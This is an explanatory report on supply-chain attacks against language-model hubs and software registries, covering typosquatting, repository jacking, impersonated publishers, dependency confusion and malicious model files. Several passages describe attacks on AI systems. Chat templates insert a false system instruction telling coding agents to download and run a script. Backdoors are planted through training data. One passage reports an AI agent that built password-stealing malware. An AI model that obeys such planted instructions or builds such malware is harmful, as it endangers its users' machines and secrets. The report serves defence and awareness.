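# Supply chain risks in obtaining third-party language models: typosquatting, repository jacking and missing content verification

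## How language models are downloaded from model hubs

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. Most users get these models from a model hub, a website that hosts models from many publishers and lets anyone download them by name. The largest hub is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, describes it as the world's main place for sharing open-weight models since 2019.

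A model's supply chain is everything between the developer who trained it and the machine that runs it, including the hub, the programs that fetch and open the files, and other websites that pass on copies. An attacker who puts different files into that chain can reach people whose computers the attacker could never break into directly. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name that users easily mistake for a trusted one. In repository jacking, the attacker registers a name that its first owner gave up, so that old references now lead to the attacker's files. An attacker can also upload harmful files under any name and rely on missing content verification, meaning that nobody checks what the files contain and do before users load them. All of these attacks target the same short download process, which usually starts with one line of code.

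### One download from start to finish

Suppose a company called Larkfield has released a model called Heron-7B on Hugging Face. A programmer who wants the model writes a line of Python that passes the text "Larkfield/Heron-7B" to a loading function in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models.

The library sends that name to the hub, which looks up the repository the name belongs to at that moment. A repository is the versioned folder that holds one model's files. If Larkfield has renamed the repository, the hub redirects the request to the new address. The request contains the name but no information about the company behind it, so the hub cannot check whether the programmer meant a different publisher.

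Code that downloads a model usually doesn't specify a version, so it gets the latest one. The first example in the download guide of Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, under the heading "From latest version", gives only a repository name and a file name. The library stores downloaded files in a local cache that keeps versions separate, and on later runs it downloads only what has changed on the hub. A program can therefore load new files when it restarts, even if nobody has changed its code.

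The library then reads the model's type and size from the configuration file, builds a matching network and loads the weights into it. It also loads the tokenizer, which splits text into the small units that the model processes. The model is then ready to use.

The programmer did not have to visit Heron-7B's page on the hub. In some cases no person chooses the name either. Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision. They are becoming a direct source of visits to the hub, according to Hugging Face's analysis of its own traffic from January to August 2026, summarised in news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026).

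### Names, owners and versions

The part of the name before the slash is the namespace. On Hugging Face it belongs either to a single user, as in osanseviero/fashion_brands_patterns, or to an organisation, as in facebook/bart-large-xsum (both examples are from Hugging Face's *Uploading models*). Every member of an organisation can add to its repositories. Larkfield's files may therefore come from any of forty employees, or from someone who has obtained one of their passwords.

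In the name Larkfield/Heron-7B, only one account at a time can hold the namespace Larkfield, but anyone can publish a Heron-7B in their own namespace. Many people do this honestly with popular models after converting the weights to another format or training the model further. The namespace is therefore nearly the only part of the name that indicates who published the files, and it is only an account name that somebody was the first to register.

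Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists only an account and an access token as the set-up for publishers. The token is a secret string of characters that lets a program use the account. Creating an organisation requires just as little.

Model hubs track versions with Git, the system that most programmers use to record changes to files. Each recorded change is a commit, and Git computes a hash for it, a short fingerprint that differs if any byte of the files or their history differs. A user can request a version by branch, tag or commit hash. A branch is a label that moves forward with every new commit, and "latest version" in practice means the newest commit on the default branch. A tag is a label such as "v1.0" that normally stays where the publisher put it, although the publisher can move it. A commit hash identifies one exact state of the repository, so requesting a version by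 its hash protects the user from later changes to the files.

A user who requests a model by name alone can get different files on different days, and attackers have exploited this. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes an account called Mir2k that uploaded two models with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of each file. At first, nothing in the models used the trojan. On 26 November 2026, days after the upload, Mir2k changed both repositories, keeping their names, so that the models' replies included a request to run a line of code that unpacks the trojan.

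### What a repository holds

A model download usually includes several kinds of file besides the weights, which take up most of the space. The user's machine handles each kind differently.

| Part | What it holds | What happens to it after the download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers | The library copies them into memory; with some file formats, merely opening the file can run code |
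| Configuration | The model's type, size and settings | The library builds the network from it, and it can direct the library to Python files in the repository |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting up text | The library applies it to everything the model reads and writes |
| Chat template | A small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | The script runs before every reply |
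| Documentation | A description, the licence and instructions for use | A person or a coding agent reads it and may follow the instructions |
| Remote code | Python files, mostly for unusual model designs | The library runs them if the user allows it |

Models for personal computers often come in GGUF, a format that packs most of this into one file, so someone who thinks they are downloading only the weights also receives a script.

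Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) compared model packages with traditional software packages in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* and found that model packages have all the same components, including code and dependencies, plus weights, datasets and measures of accuracy. A model therefore has at least as much to inspect as a program, and its largest part, the weights, consists of numbers that no one can read.

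Everything listed in the table comes from a stranger. Hugging Face says publishers may upload "checkpoints, configs, and any other files" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). One of these files, the chat template, is easy to overlook because neither it nor the text it adds appears in the chat window. Düzgün found models from a second account, timdedid, whose templates insert a false system instruction when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The instruction tells any agent with access to the command line to download and run a script. This attack doesn't involve the weights, and a user who had tested the model on a hundred questions without that phrase would have seen normal answers.

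### Hugging Face and the other hubs

Hugging Face offered a little over 60,000 models when Jiang and colleagues studied it, fifty times as many as the next largest hub they examined. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories in a scan on 26 November 2026. No staff could review uploads at that scale, so any check on content has to be automatic.

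According to news.baeke.info, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, has agreed to buy the model hub Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). He said the hub reaches more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies, and promised to keep it open to every model builder. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Reuters, as quoted in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). As of 4 December the purchase still needed regulators' clearance, and the companies aimed to close it in the first half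 of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Some other hubs matter a good deal in particular places. ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba started, is an important one in China. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) listed the fifteen most popular hubs in July 2024. Hugging Face had 752,269 models, about 89% of the list's total, and ModelScope had 5,749. Those counts are more than two years old, and ModelScope's in particular has probably changed a lot.

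Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, has its own public library from which users download models by name. Large cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google, offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues, so customers can run them on rented machines without visiting Hugging Face.

These secondary channels make it harder to withdraw a bad file. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories from Düzgün's scan. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that one of the timdedid models was still available in Ollama's library that day, with 173 downloads listed on its page. KIberblick's editors did not download the model, but the hash Ollama lists for the file matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies already on users' disks.

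### Three questions about one model

Before running Heron-7B, a careful user needs to check that the repository is the one they meant to use, that the files are the ones its publisher released, and that the content of those files is safe. These require separate checks because any one of them can fail while the other two pass.

Suppose the programmer types "Larkfeild/Heron-7B". A hobbyist happens to hold that name and has uploaded a harmless but poor model. The programmer receives exactly what the hobbyist released, but it is the wrong model.

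Or suppose the programmer spells the name correctly, but someone has stolen a Larkfield employee's access token and tested it by replacing the weights with those of a different, harmless model. The repository is the right one and its content is safe, but Larkfield never released these files.

A user may also download the right model, with its files exactly as Larkfield published them, and still get a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This can happen if an outsider planted text in the data Larkfield used to train Heron-7B and the company published the model without knowing.

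The cases call for different checks. Reading the name carefully catches only the hobbyist's model. Comparing the files' hashes with a list that Larkfield publishes elsewhere exposes the thief's swap but not the backdoor, because Larkfield computed the list from the backdoored files. A malware scanner correctly passes the first two models and very likely passes the backdoored one too, because the harm is in its weights.

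A correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong repository. If Larkfield gives up its account and a stranger registers the name, the programmer's old line of code will point to the stranger's account, because the code identifies the publisher only by name.

Many users rely on the publisher's reputation to judge a model. Jiang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, and found that they commonly pick models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they expect those companies to have cleaned their training data carefully. The sample was small and recruited from the hub's most prolific uploaders, so the ordinary user is probably less careful. Choosing by reputation is sensible, since a well-known company has more to lose from a bad release. But users see that reputation only through the namespace, so if the namespace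 is false, their reason for trusting the model no longer holds.

### What the attacker starts with

An attacker needs only a free account to create repositories, upload any files to them and give the models any name. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or the real publisher's account. In their threat model, which describes what an attacker can do, Zhao and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can create repositories and upload files through the hub's public pages. Attackers can also use stolen access tokens or abandoned names to exploit someone else's reputation.

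ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the security company JFrog's findings about a malicious upload in November 2026. A new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a name borrowed from Meta's Llama models. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, but no working model. An AI agent had built the program, and its test run sent the agent's own secrets to the internet. Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name with a repository that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

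Most models have fewer than 200 downloads, so a harmful repository under an unknown name will usually go unnoticed. This gives attackers a reason to imitate a trusted name or take over an old one. They can also attract users by offering something the well-known publishers do not. Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of their safety training. People who want such a model have to get it from a third party, often one they know nothing about. At least four of the five malicious repositories in Düzgün's scan were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

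The attack worked moderately well. By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads between them, an average of 486, which is more than the great majority of models on the hub ever get. But Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün explains, and the trojan in the Mir2k models started only if the user copied and ran the line that the model printed. The title of Düzgün's article therefore goes too far in calling these downloads victims.

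## Earlier attacks on software repositories

Programmers downloaded other people's code by name long before they downloaded language models that way. A package is a reusable piece of software, and a registry is a public website that hosts packages from many publishers. The npm registry hosts JavaScript packages, and PyPI hosts Python packages. GitHub, which runs npm, also hosts the source code for many packages. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, to work. A program called a package manager downloads these automatically, so installing one package may bring in dozens of others.

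Attackers have exploited this arrangement for about a decade, in the same three ways that a download of Heron-7B can go wrong. The user can request the wrong name, the name can belong to the wrong owner, or the right account can supply harmful files.

### Asking for the wrong name

In 2015 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, wanted to know how many programmers mistype a package's name when they install it. As he reported in *Typosquatting package managers* (2016), he uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby registry, over several months. He made up some of the names himself, such as coffe-script for coffee-script. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, a program generated 166 of them using edit distance, the number of letters one must change to turn one word into another. A few were names of components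 that came with Python but that nobody had registered on PyPI, such as urllib2.

All three package managers let a package run its own code during installation, so the victim did not have to use the package. Tschacher's code sent a short report to a university server and warned the user about the likely mistake. Reports came from 17,289 distinct internet addresses, 15,221 of them through PyPI. At least 43.6% of the machines ran the code with administrator rights, which would have given a real attacker full control of them.

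Misspellings account for only part of this result. The average package had 92 installations, but urllib2 had 3,929 in almost two weeks from users who spelled the name correctly and wrongly assumed that it was a package on PyPI. Tschacher also received records of earlier installation commands from 1,454 machines. On 90 of them, someone had tried to install "git", a package that did not exist on PyPI. An attacker can therefore get many installations by registering names that people expect to exist.

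In 2017 an npm user called hacktask used the same method to steal data. On 19 July hacktask began publishing packages with names close to popular ones, including crossenv, an imitation of cross-env. When a programmer installed crossenv, it sent hacktask the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Another user reported the problem to npm on 1 August, and npm removed about 40 packages.

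By then crossenv had 679 downloads, but npm estimated that at most 50 people had really installed it. npm explained that servers that keep copies of the registry download every new package, so any package gets 30 to 40 downloads without a single user. Hacktask had also published 16 versions of crossenv, and the servers copied each one. Tschacher's figure is more reliable because he counted machines that ran the code. Download counts for malicious models probably also overstate the number of victims.

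Some attackers publish a harmless package first and add the malware later. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) examined 240 malicious npm packages with misleading names and found that 32 (13.3%) received their malware at least five days after release. A registry that scans only a package's first version will miss this malware. Similarly, a scan of Mir2k's models for harmful instructions would have found none before the later change.

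Language models now make naming mistakes too. Programmers often ask a coding assistant to fetch a GitHub project by its short name, for example "clone librepods", without naming its owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that language models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. Anyone could have registered some of the invented addresses, and commercial coding assistants repeated the mistakes in the commands they ran. The rate is probably lower for older, famous projects, but an attacker can query the same models in advance to learn which wrong names they tend to produce.

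### Reaching the wrong owner through the right name

A GitHub address consists of an owner's account name and a project name, much like a model's name on Hugging Face. When an owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old addresses to the new ones, but anyone can then register the old account name. If a stranger does so and creates a project with the old project name, the redirect stops, and programs that use the old address get the stranger's files without showing an error.

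In *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking*, Aqua Security tested 1% of the 125 million repository names in a public log of GitHub activity from June 2019 and found that 36,983 of them, or 2.95% of the sample, were exposed. This is an upper bound, because Aqua did not account for GitHub's ban on reusing some popular names. An installation script from the ride-hailing company Lyft used one of the exposed names to download and run files from an account that no longer existed. Google's installation instructions pointed to the old account of Socratic, a company Google had bought in 2018. Both companies fixed the problem after Aqua contacted them.

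GitHub's ban, introduced in 2018, permanently retires a combination of owner and project name if users cloned the project (downloaded a full copy) more than 100 times in the week before the owner renamed the account. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, the rule now also covers actions listed on GitHub's marketplace and projects used more than 100 times that week in GitHub Actions, its automation service. Projects that become popular after the name change are not protected. Aqua also notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways around the ban.

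In *Supply Chain Insecurity*, Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026) measured how many abandoned addresses could still be taken over despite the ban. Of 83,632 GitHub repositories that supply code to CocoaPods, a package system for Apple apps, 5,056 (6.05%) had abandoned addresses. Of these, 236 redirected to a project that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked). The researchers typed each of the 236 old names into GitHub's form for creating a repository, which shows whether a name is retired, without creating the repository. They could have taken 186 of them, or 79%.

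Of the exposed repositories, 42 had more than 1,000 stars. This surprised the researchers, who expected GitHub to have retired names with more than 5,000 downloads. But according to GitHub's documentation, that threshold applies only to container images (ready-to-run bundles of software), so it does not protect ordinary repositories.

Eighty of the 9,212 apps in the study's main collection used a library with an exposed address. Judging by their Android versions, three of these apps had more than 100 million installations each. None of the 80 requested the library by its hash, which would have made a substitution fail.

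Owners also abandon names by deleting their accounts, and GitHub makes those names available again after 90 days. Abandoned names can put AI agents at risk, because agents often use small programs called MCP servers to reach outside tools and data. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 304 renamed GitHub accounts whose old names an attacker could register to take over such servers.

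Attackers can also exploit package names that their owners haven't abandoned. Many companies keep private packages in their own registry. An attacker who learns the name of one can publish a package with the same name in the public registry. Some package managers check both registries and, depending on their settings, install the public one. The security researcher Alex Birsan introduced this attack, called dependency confusion, in 2021 and showed that it worked against the package managers for Python and JavaScript. The package managers for Rust and Java avoid the problem by requiring programmers to specify the source of each private package.

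Schmidt and colleagues repeated the attack with CocoaPods. Apple apps often reveal the names of the private libraries inside them, so the researchers collected names from the apps of 105 companies that invite security tests. Apps from 34 of these companies contained names that nobody had registered publicly. The researchers published harmless packages under some of these names, and computers at nine companies, including Microsoft, installed and ran them.

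Dependency confusion reached AI developers at the end of 2022. The nightly build, or test version, of PyTorch, the library that most language models run on, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. Someone uploaded a malicious torchtriton to PyPI, and the PyPI copy took precedence, according to a PyTorch statement quoted in Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*. The stable version was safe, but in *Compromised nightly dependency* PyTorch told everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux with pip, Python's package manager, between 25 and 30 December to remove it.

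The malicious torchtriton package collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, according to the security company Bitdefender. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) records that its creator later denied malicious intent and promised that the data was gone. Victims had no way to check this. Reading package names carefully would not have helped them, because they had asked only for PyTorch and the package manager had requested torchtriton automatically.

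### Harmful files from the right account

In 2018 Dominic Tarr maintained event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. A stranger called right9ctrl made several useful contributions and then offered to take over. Tarr, who had lost interest, agreed. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr explained that he had written the code for fun and warned that many other packages had become a burden to their authors.

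The new maintainer published a first release on 4 September and made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream. *Compromised npm Package* reports that flatmap-stream's code on GitHub looked harmless, but the version on npm contained extra code. npm does not require the two to match. The extra code stole the keys to users' money in Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and did nothing in every other program that used event-stream, much like a backdoor in a model that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

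The discovery was partly luck. Wayne recounts in *Stamping on eventstream* that the malicious code used an outdated encryption function and someone noticed. The problem became public on 20 November. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, its security team heard of it on 26 November and removed the malicious packages. No check on names and owners would have caught the attack, because Tarr had voluntarily given right9ctrl control of event-stream.

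Another attacker followed a similar plan with XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on it for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with hidden code that could give an attacker access to other people's servers. Part of that code was in the release archives but not in the public source. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the hidden code while investigating why logins had become half a second slower. Schmidt and colleagues describe both attacks as closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to the technical flaws they studied.

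Since September 2025, attackers on npm have used malware that spreads by itself instead of slowly winning trust. The original version is called Shai-Hulud. When a programmer installs an infected package, the malware searches the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it finds a token for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the victim's packages and publishes them, which spreads it to their users.

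GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company learned of the Shai-Hulud attack on npm on 14 September 2025 and removed more than 500 packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives a similar number in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). But SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions of them, so the first two figures may be for versions rather than packages. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that some of the packages belonged to the security company CrowdStrike.

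A descendant called ChainDrop spread faster. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) traces the attack to 4 August 2026, when an attacker took control of the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a storage library with more than 150 million downloads a week. The attacker added infected files to keyv's source code and started the project's automatic release process, which published the infected version at 09:35 UTC. By 13:20 the malware had reached 444 packages and 2,212 versions. Eleven of the packages were Wray's, and the malware had published the other 433 with tokens stolen from other maintainers.

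CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a different count of over 1,300 versions two days later. The two billion monthly installs in the headline of Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) are the normal traffic of the affected packages, not the number of machines ChainDrop infected.

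npm had a defence that should have helped with a case like this. A package can come with a signed build record, which proves which version of the source code it was built from and which automated process built it. The infected keyv had a valid record. It correctly identified the attacker's change as the source, but it could not show that Wray had never approved that change. Anyone relying on these records would have accepted the package. Model publishers who sign their files face the same limit if a thief controls the account that starts the signing.

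### What the registries changed

Tschacher recommended in 2016 that package managers stop running a package's code during installation. npm made this the default in version 12, released on 8 July 2026 (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Users can still allow scripts from packages they trust. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) adds that the new version no longer fetches dependencies directly from Git addresses unless the user allows it, which also removes one route for repository jacking. ChainDrop appeared four weeks after the release and relied mainly on installation scripts. npm 12 blocks these by default, so ChainDrop probably spread through older versions.

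Registries have also made accounts harder to steal. According to the blogger Stéphane Robert, PyPI has required two-factor login, a password plus a second proof of identity such as a security key, since January 2024. Schmidt and colleagues think this largely stops attackers from taking over publishers' accounts through expired email domains. CocoaPods has no such rule and sends login links by email. They found 213 libraries there whose owners had registered with email domains that anyone could buy. They list two-factor login on npm as optional. Since June 2026, npm has blocked important accounts from publishing for 72 hours after a change of email address, which gives the real owner time to react.

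Several registries offer trusted publishing, which lets an approved automated process release a package without a permanent access token that malware could steal. PyPI introduced it in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. ChainDrop's attacker got around it by controlling the GitHub account that starts the process. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds each release until a person approves it with a second factor. This could have stopped the infected keyv release, but maintainers have to turn it on.

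Waiting before installing a new release is a simpler defence. GitHub reports that its Dependabot service, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited three days by default since July 2026. The infected keyv was npm's latest version for about an hour and 40 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have protected users from it. This works because security companies scan new releases straight away. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, flagged the ChainDrop packages within minutes. But waiting a few days would not have helped with event-stream, whose malicious code went unnoticed for weeks.

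There is no sign that attacks have fallen overall. GitHub says that publishers add over 30,000 packages to npm each day and that hundreds of new packages contain malicious code. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues recorded 301 confirmed attacks with misleading names in the first three months that a security company used their detection tool. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single campaign that has published eight malicious packages since August 2023. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the Shai-Hulud malware appeared in four new npm releases in September 2026, so even documented malware could get into the registry.

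These figures do not establish a trend, because the registries keep growing and scanners find more than they used to. The change in methods is clearer. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that self-spreading attacks went from novel to ordinary during 2026. An attacker who steals a popular maintainer's account does not need a look-alike name.

### Packages and models compared

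| | Software packages | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Names | A single word on PyPI; npm also allows an owner's name in front | Owner and model name, as on GitHub |
| Use of a famous name by others | Often a warning sign | Normal for converted or further trained versions |
| Reading the contents | People can read the source code | Nobody can read the weights |
| Rebuilding from the original material | Often possible | Rarely possible, because the training data is usually private and training is expensive |
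| Origins | The package lists its dependencies, and the package manager fetches them | The publisher may name a parent model, often without proof |
| How harm reaches the user | Code runs during installation or use | Code runs when the model loads or replies, or the weights themselves produce harmful answers |

The lessons about ownership carry over well, since abandoned names and stolen tokens are dangers on model hubs too.

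Look-alike names are harder to judge on a model hub than in a package registry. A registry can reasonably be suspicious of a new package called crossenv, but thousands of honest publishers use "Llama" in the names of their models. Model names also contain more information than package names. *I see models being a whole other thing* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and compared popular model and package names. Packages have names like "chalk" and "requests", while a typical model name includes the design, the size and sometimes the training data. Users rely on these details when they choose a model, although the publisher can write anything. The researchers built a program that identifies a model's type from its structure with 94% accuracy, so a computer can check part of the name, but the program cannot identify who trained the model.

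The analogy is most misleading about inspection. Readable code did not prevent the attacks on event-stream and XZ Utils, because hardly anyone was reading it. But once investigators had a reason to look, they could find the harmful lines and work out what they did. StepSecurity compared the infected keyv with the previous version and found two added files and a few changed lines, while the library's own code was unchanged. The same comparison between two sets of weights would show millions of changed numbers, which is also what legitimate training produces.

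Models are in some ways easier to protect than packages. Installing a package can bring in dozens of others that the programmer has never heard of, but most projects use only a few models, so a team can check the owner and version of each one by hand. An attacker also can't include code in a model that comes without scripts and in a format that holds only numbers.

Cleaning up after an attack is harder with models than with software packages. When npm removed flatmap-stream, anyone could search for the packages that listed it as a dependency. A hub that disables a backdoored model can find the models derived from it this way only if their publishers named it as the parent. A copy that someone has trained further and renamed may still contain the backdoor.

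## Look-alike names and impersonated publishers

An uploader on Hugging Face can take any unclaimed namespace and give a model any name, so either part of a model's full name can be false. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of confusing names in package registries and on Hugging Face, traces the problem to these loose rules, which let honest engineers follow different naming habits but also let attackers pick misleading names.

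### Which part of the name is false

The simplest deception is to misspell a publisher's name, such as Larkfeild for Larkfield. Some misspellings are hard to see in Hugging Face's font because the digit 1 and the letter i look much like the letter l, as zabuqasem notes in *What enables malicious models*. Attackers seem to use misspellings less on model hubs than on package registries, probably because people copy long model names from web pages instead of typing them.

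One typosquatting package, huggingface-hubs, added a letter to the name of huggingface-hub, Hugging Face's own Python library for downloading models. *Malicious code in huggingface-hubs (PyPI)* (2024), an entry in the public database OSV, reports that installing the package sent the computer's name, the user's name and a folder path to the package's author. OSV lists it as probably part of a security test.

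An attacker can also keep the real model name and invent a plausible publisher. In May 2026, Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated openai/privacy-filter in this way. The name "Open-OSS" is believable because OSS is a common abbreviation for open-source software, but the account had no connection to OpenAI.

Some attackers use the name of a model that its developer has not released yet. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles, a researcher at JFrog, describes dtonala/DeepSeek-R2, a fake repository that installed a cryptocurrency miner. DeepSeek had released R1 and users were waiting for R2, so there was no official R2 to compare the fake with. The file format was a clue, because DeepSeek publishes its models in safetensors, which holds only numbers, and the fake used a PyTorch format that can also hold code.

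Mir2k, the account that hid a trojan in two models in November 2026, may have planned something similar. Of the 14 repositories it created on 22 November, 12 were empty and had the names of models that people expected soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

An account can also use a company's exact name without belonging to that company. In 2024, while scanning more than 500,000 models on Hugging Face, the security company Protect AI found accounts impersonating Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile, 23andMe and others. According to *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, several of these accounts hosted models with malicious code. One repository, alshaya/mobilenet, appeared to come from the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer, but opening the model sent the user's environment variables to an outside server. Another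 account, facebook-llama, imitated meta-llama, the official home of Meta's Llama models. One of its repositories held three Python files that contacted an outside website when someone used the model with remote code allowed.

Protect AI did not identify the people behind these accounts, and some of them may have been security testers. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) describes using malicious models in security tests and calls registering a company's name "organization confusion". This can work even if nobody at the company downloads a model. As zabuqasem explains, whoever holds the name can invite the company's engineers to join, and the invitation comes from Hugging Face's own domain. Engineers who accept then work in an organisation the attacker controls.

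Malicious models are hardest to recognise when they claim to be converted, shrunk or retrained versions of a famous model, because honest publishers also use famous names for such versions. Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF had 1,488 of the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün counted for five malicious models. Its name describes it as an uncensored GGUF version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which may have been accurate, because the trojan at the end of the file did not affect how the model behaved.

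Other supposed derivatives contain no model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, all posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner if the user allowed remote code to run. A tiny test model is probably a good disguise, since people download one to check that their server works and may not care who made it.

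### Open-OSS/privacy-filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its genuine address is openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The details below come from HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

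The attacker had copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real description of the model. The one difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

The program in loader.py first set up a dummy model, generated some data and printed false training messages, so to a user watching the screen it would have looked like a normal model starting up. It then called a function whose name suggested a check for damaged files. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it in a hidden window. If anything failed, no error message appeared.

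The attacker kept the command on another website, and so could change the malware without touching the repository. Even a user who had requested an exact version by its commit hash could have received new malware the next day.

On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft's built-in antivirus to ignore the next file. The script ran that file through a scheduled task whose name resembled that of the Microsoft Edge updater, then deleted the task.

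The file was an infostealer, a program that collects secrets and sends them to the attacker. It took screenshots and copied saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, along with data from Discord, cryptocurrency wallets and file-transfer programs. A stolen login cookie can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second factor. The infostealer was not set up to keep running after a restart, but a single run was enough to steal all the data it targeted.

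HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, preferably wipe it, and replace every password and key stored on it. On Linux and macOS, the hidden command failed. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

The attacker had been active since at least 24 April. HiddenLayer found six more repositories under the account anthfu, all uploaded on that day, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other five had names typical of derivatives:

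- Bonsai-8B-gguf
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF
- Qwopus-GLM-18B-Merged-GGUF
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF
- supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2

HiddenLayer says the campaign is also possibly linked to attacks on npm. On 26 April the website that supplied the infostealer was also distributing another program that contacted a server known from a malicious npm package. The Hacker News identifies the package as trevlo and says it delivered ValleyRAT, malware that researchers attribute to the Chinese hacking group Silver Fox. Shared servers are weak evidence of a shared attacker, since criminals also rent servers from one another.

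### Inflated downloads and likes

Open-OSS/privacy-filter received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that both figures were almost certainly inflated.

HiddenLayer's evidence mainly concerns the repository's likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten had any other kind of name. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed anthfu. HiddenLayer did not publish the same breakdown for a legitimate model, and real people do put digits after their names. But it is hard to believe that 98.5% of real users would follow one of two patterns, so a program very probably created most of the accounts.

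The number of victims is unknown. A script can inflate a download count by fetching the same files repeatedly, and HiddenLayer's report does not show how many of the 244,000 downloads came from scripts. Anyone who downloaded the repository was safe unless they ran the files on Windows.

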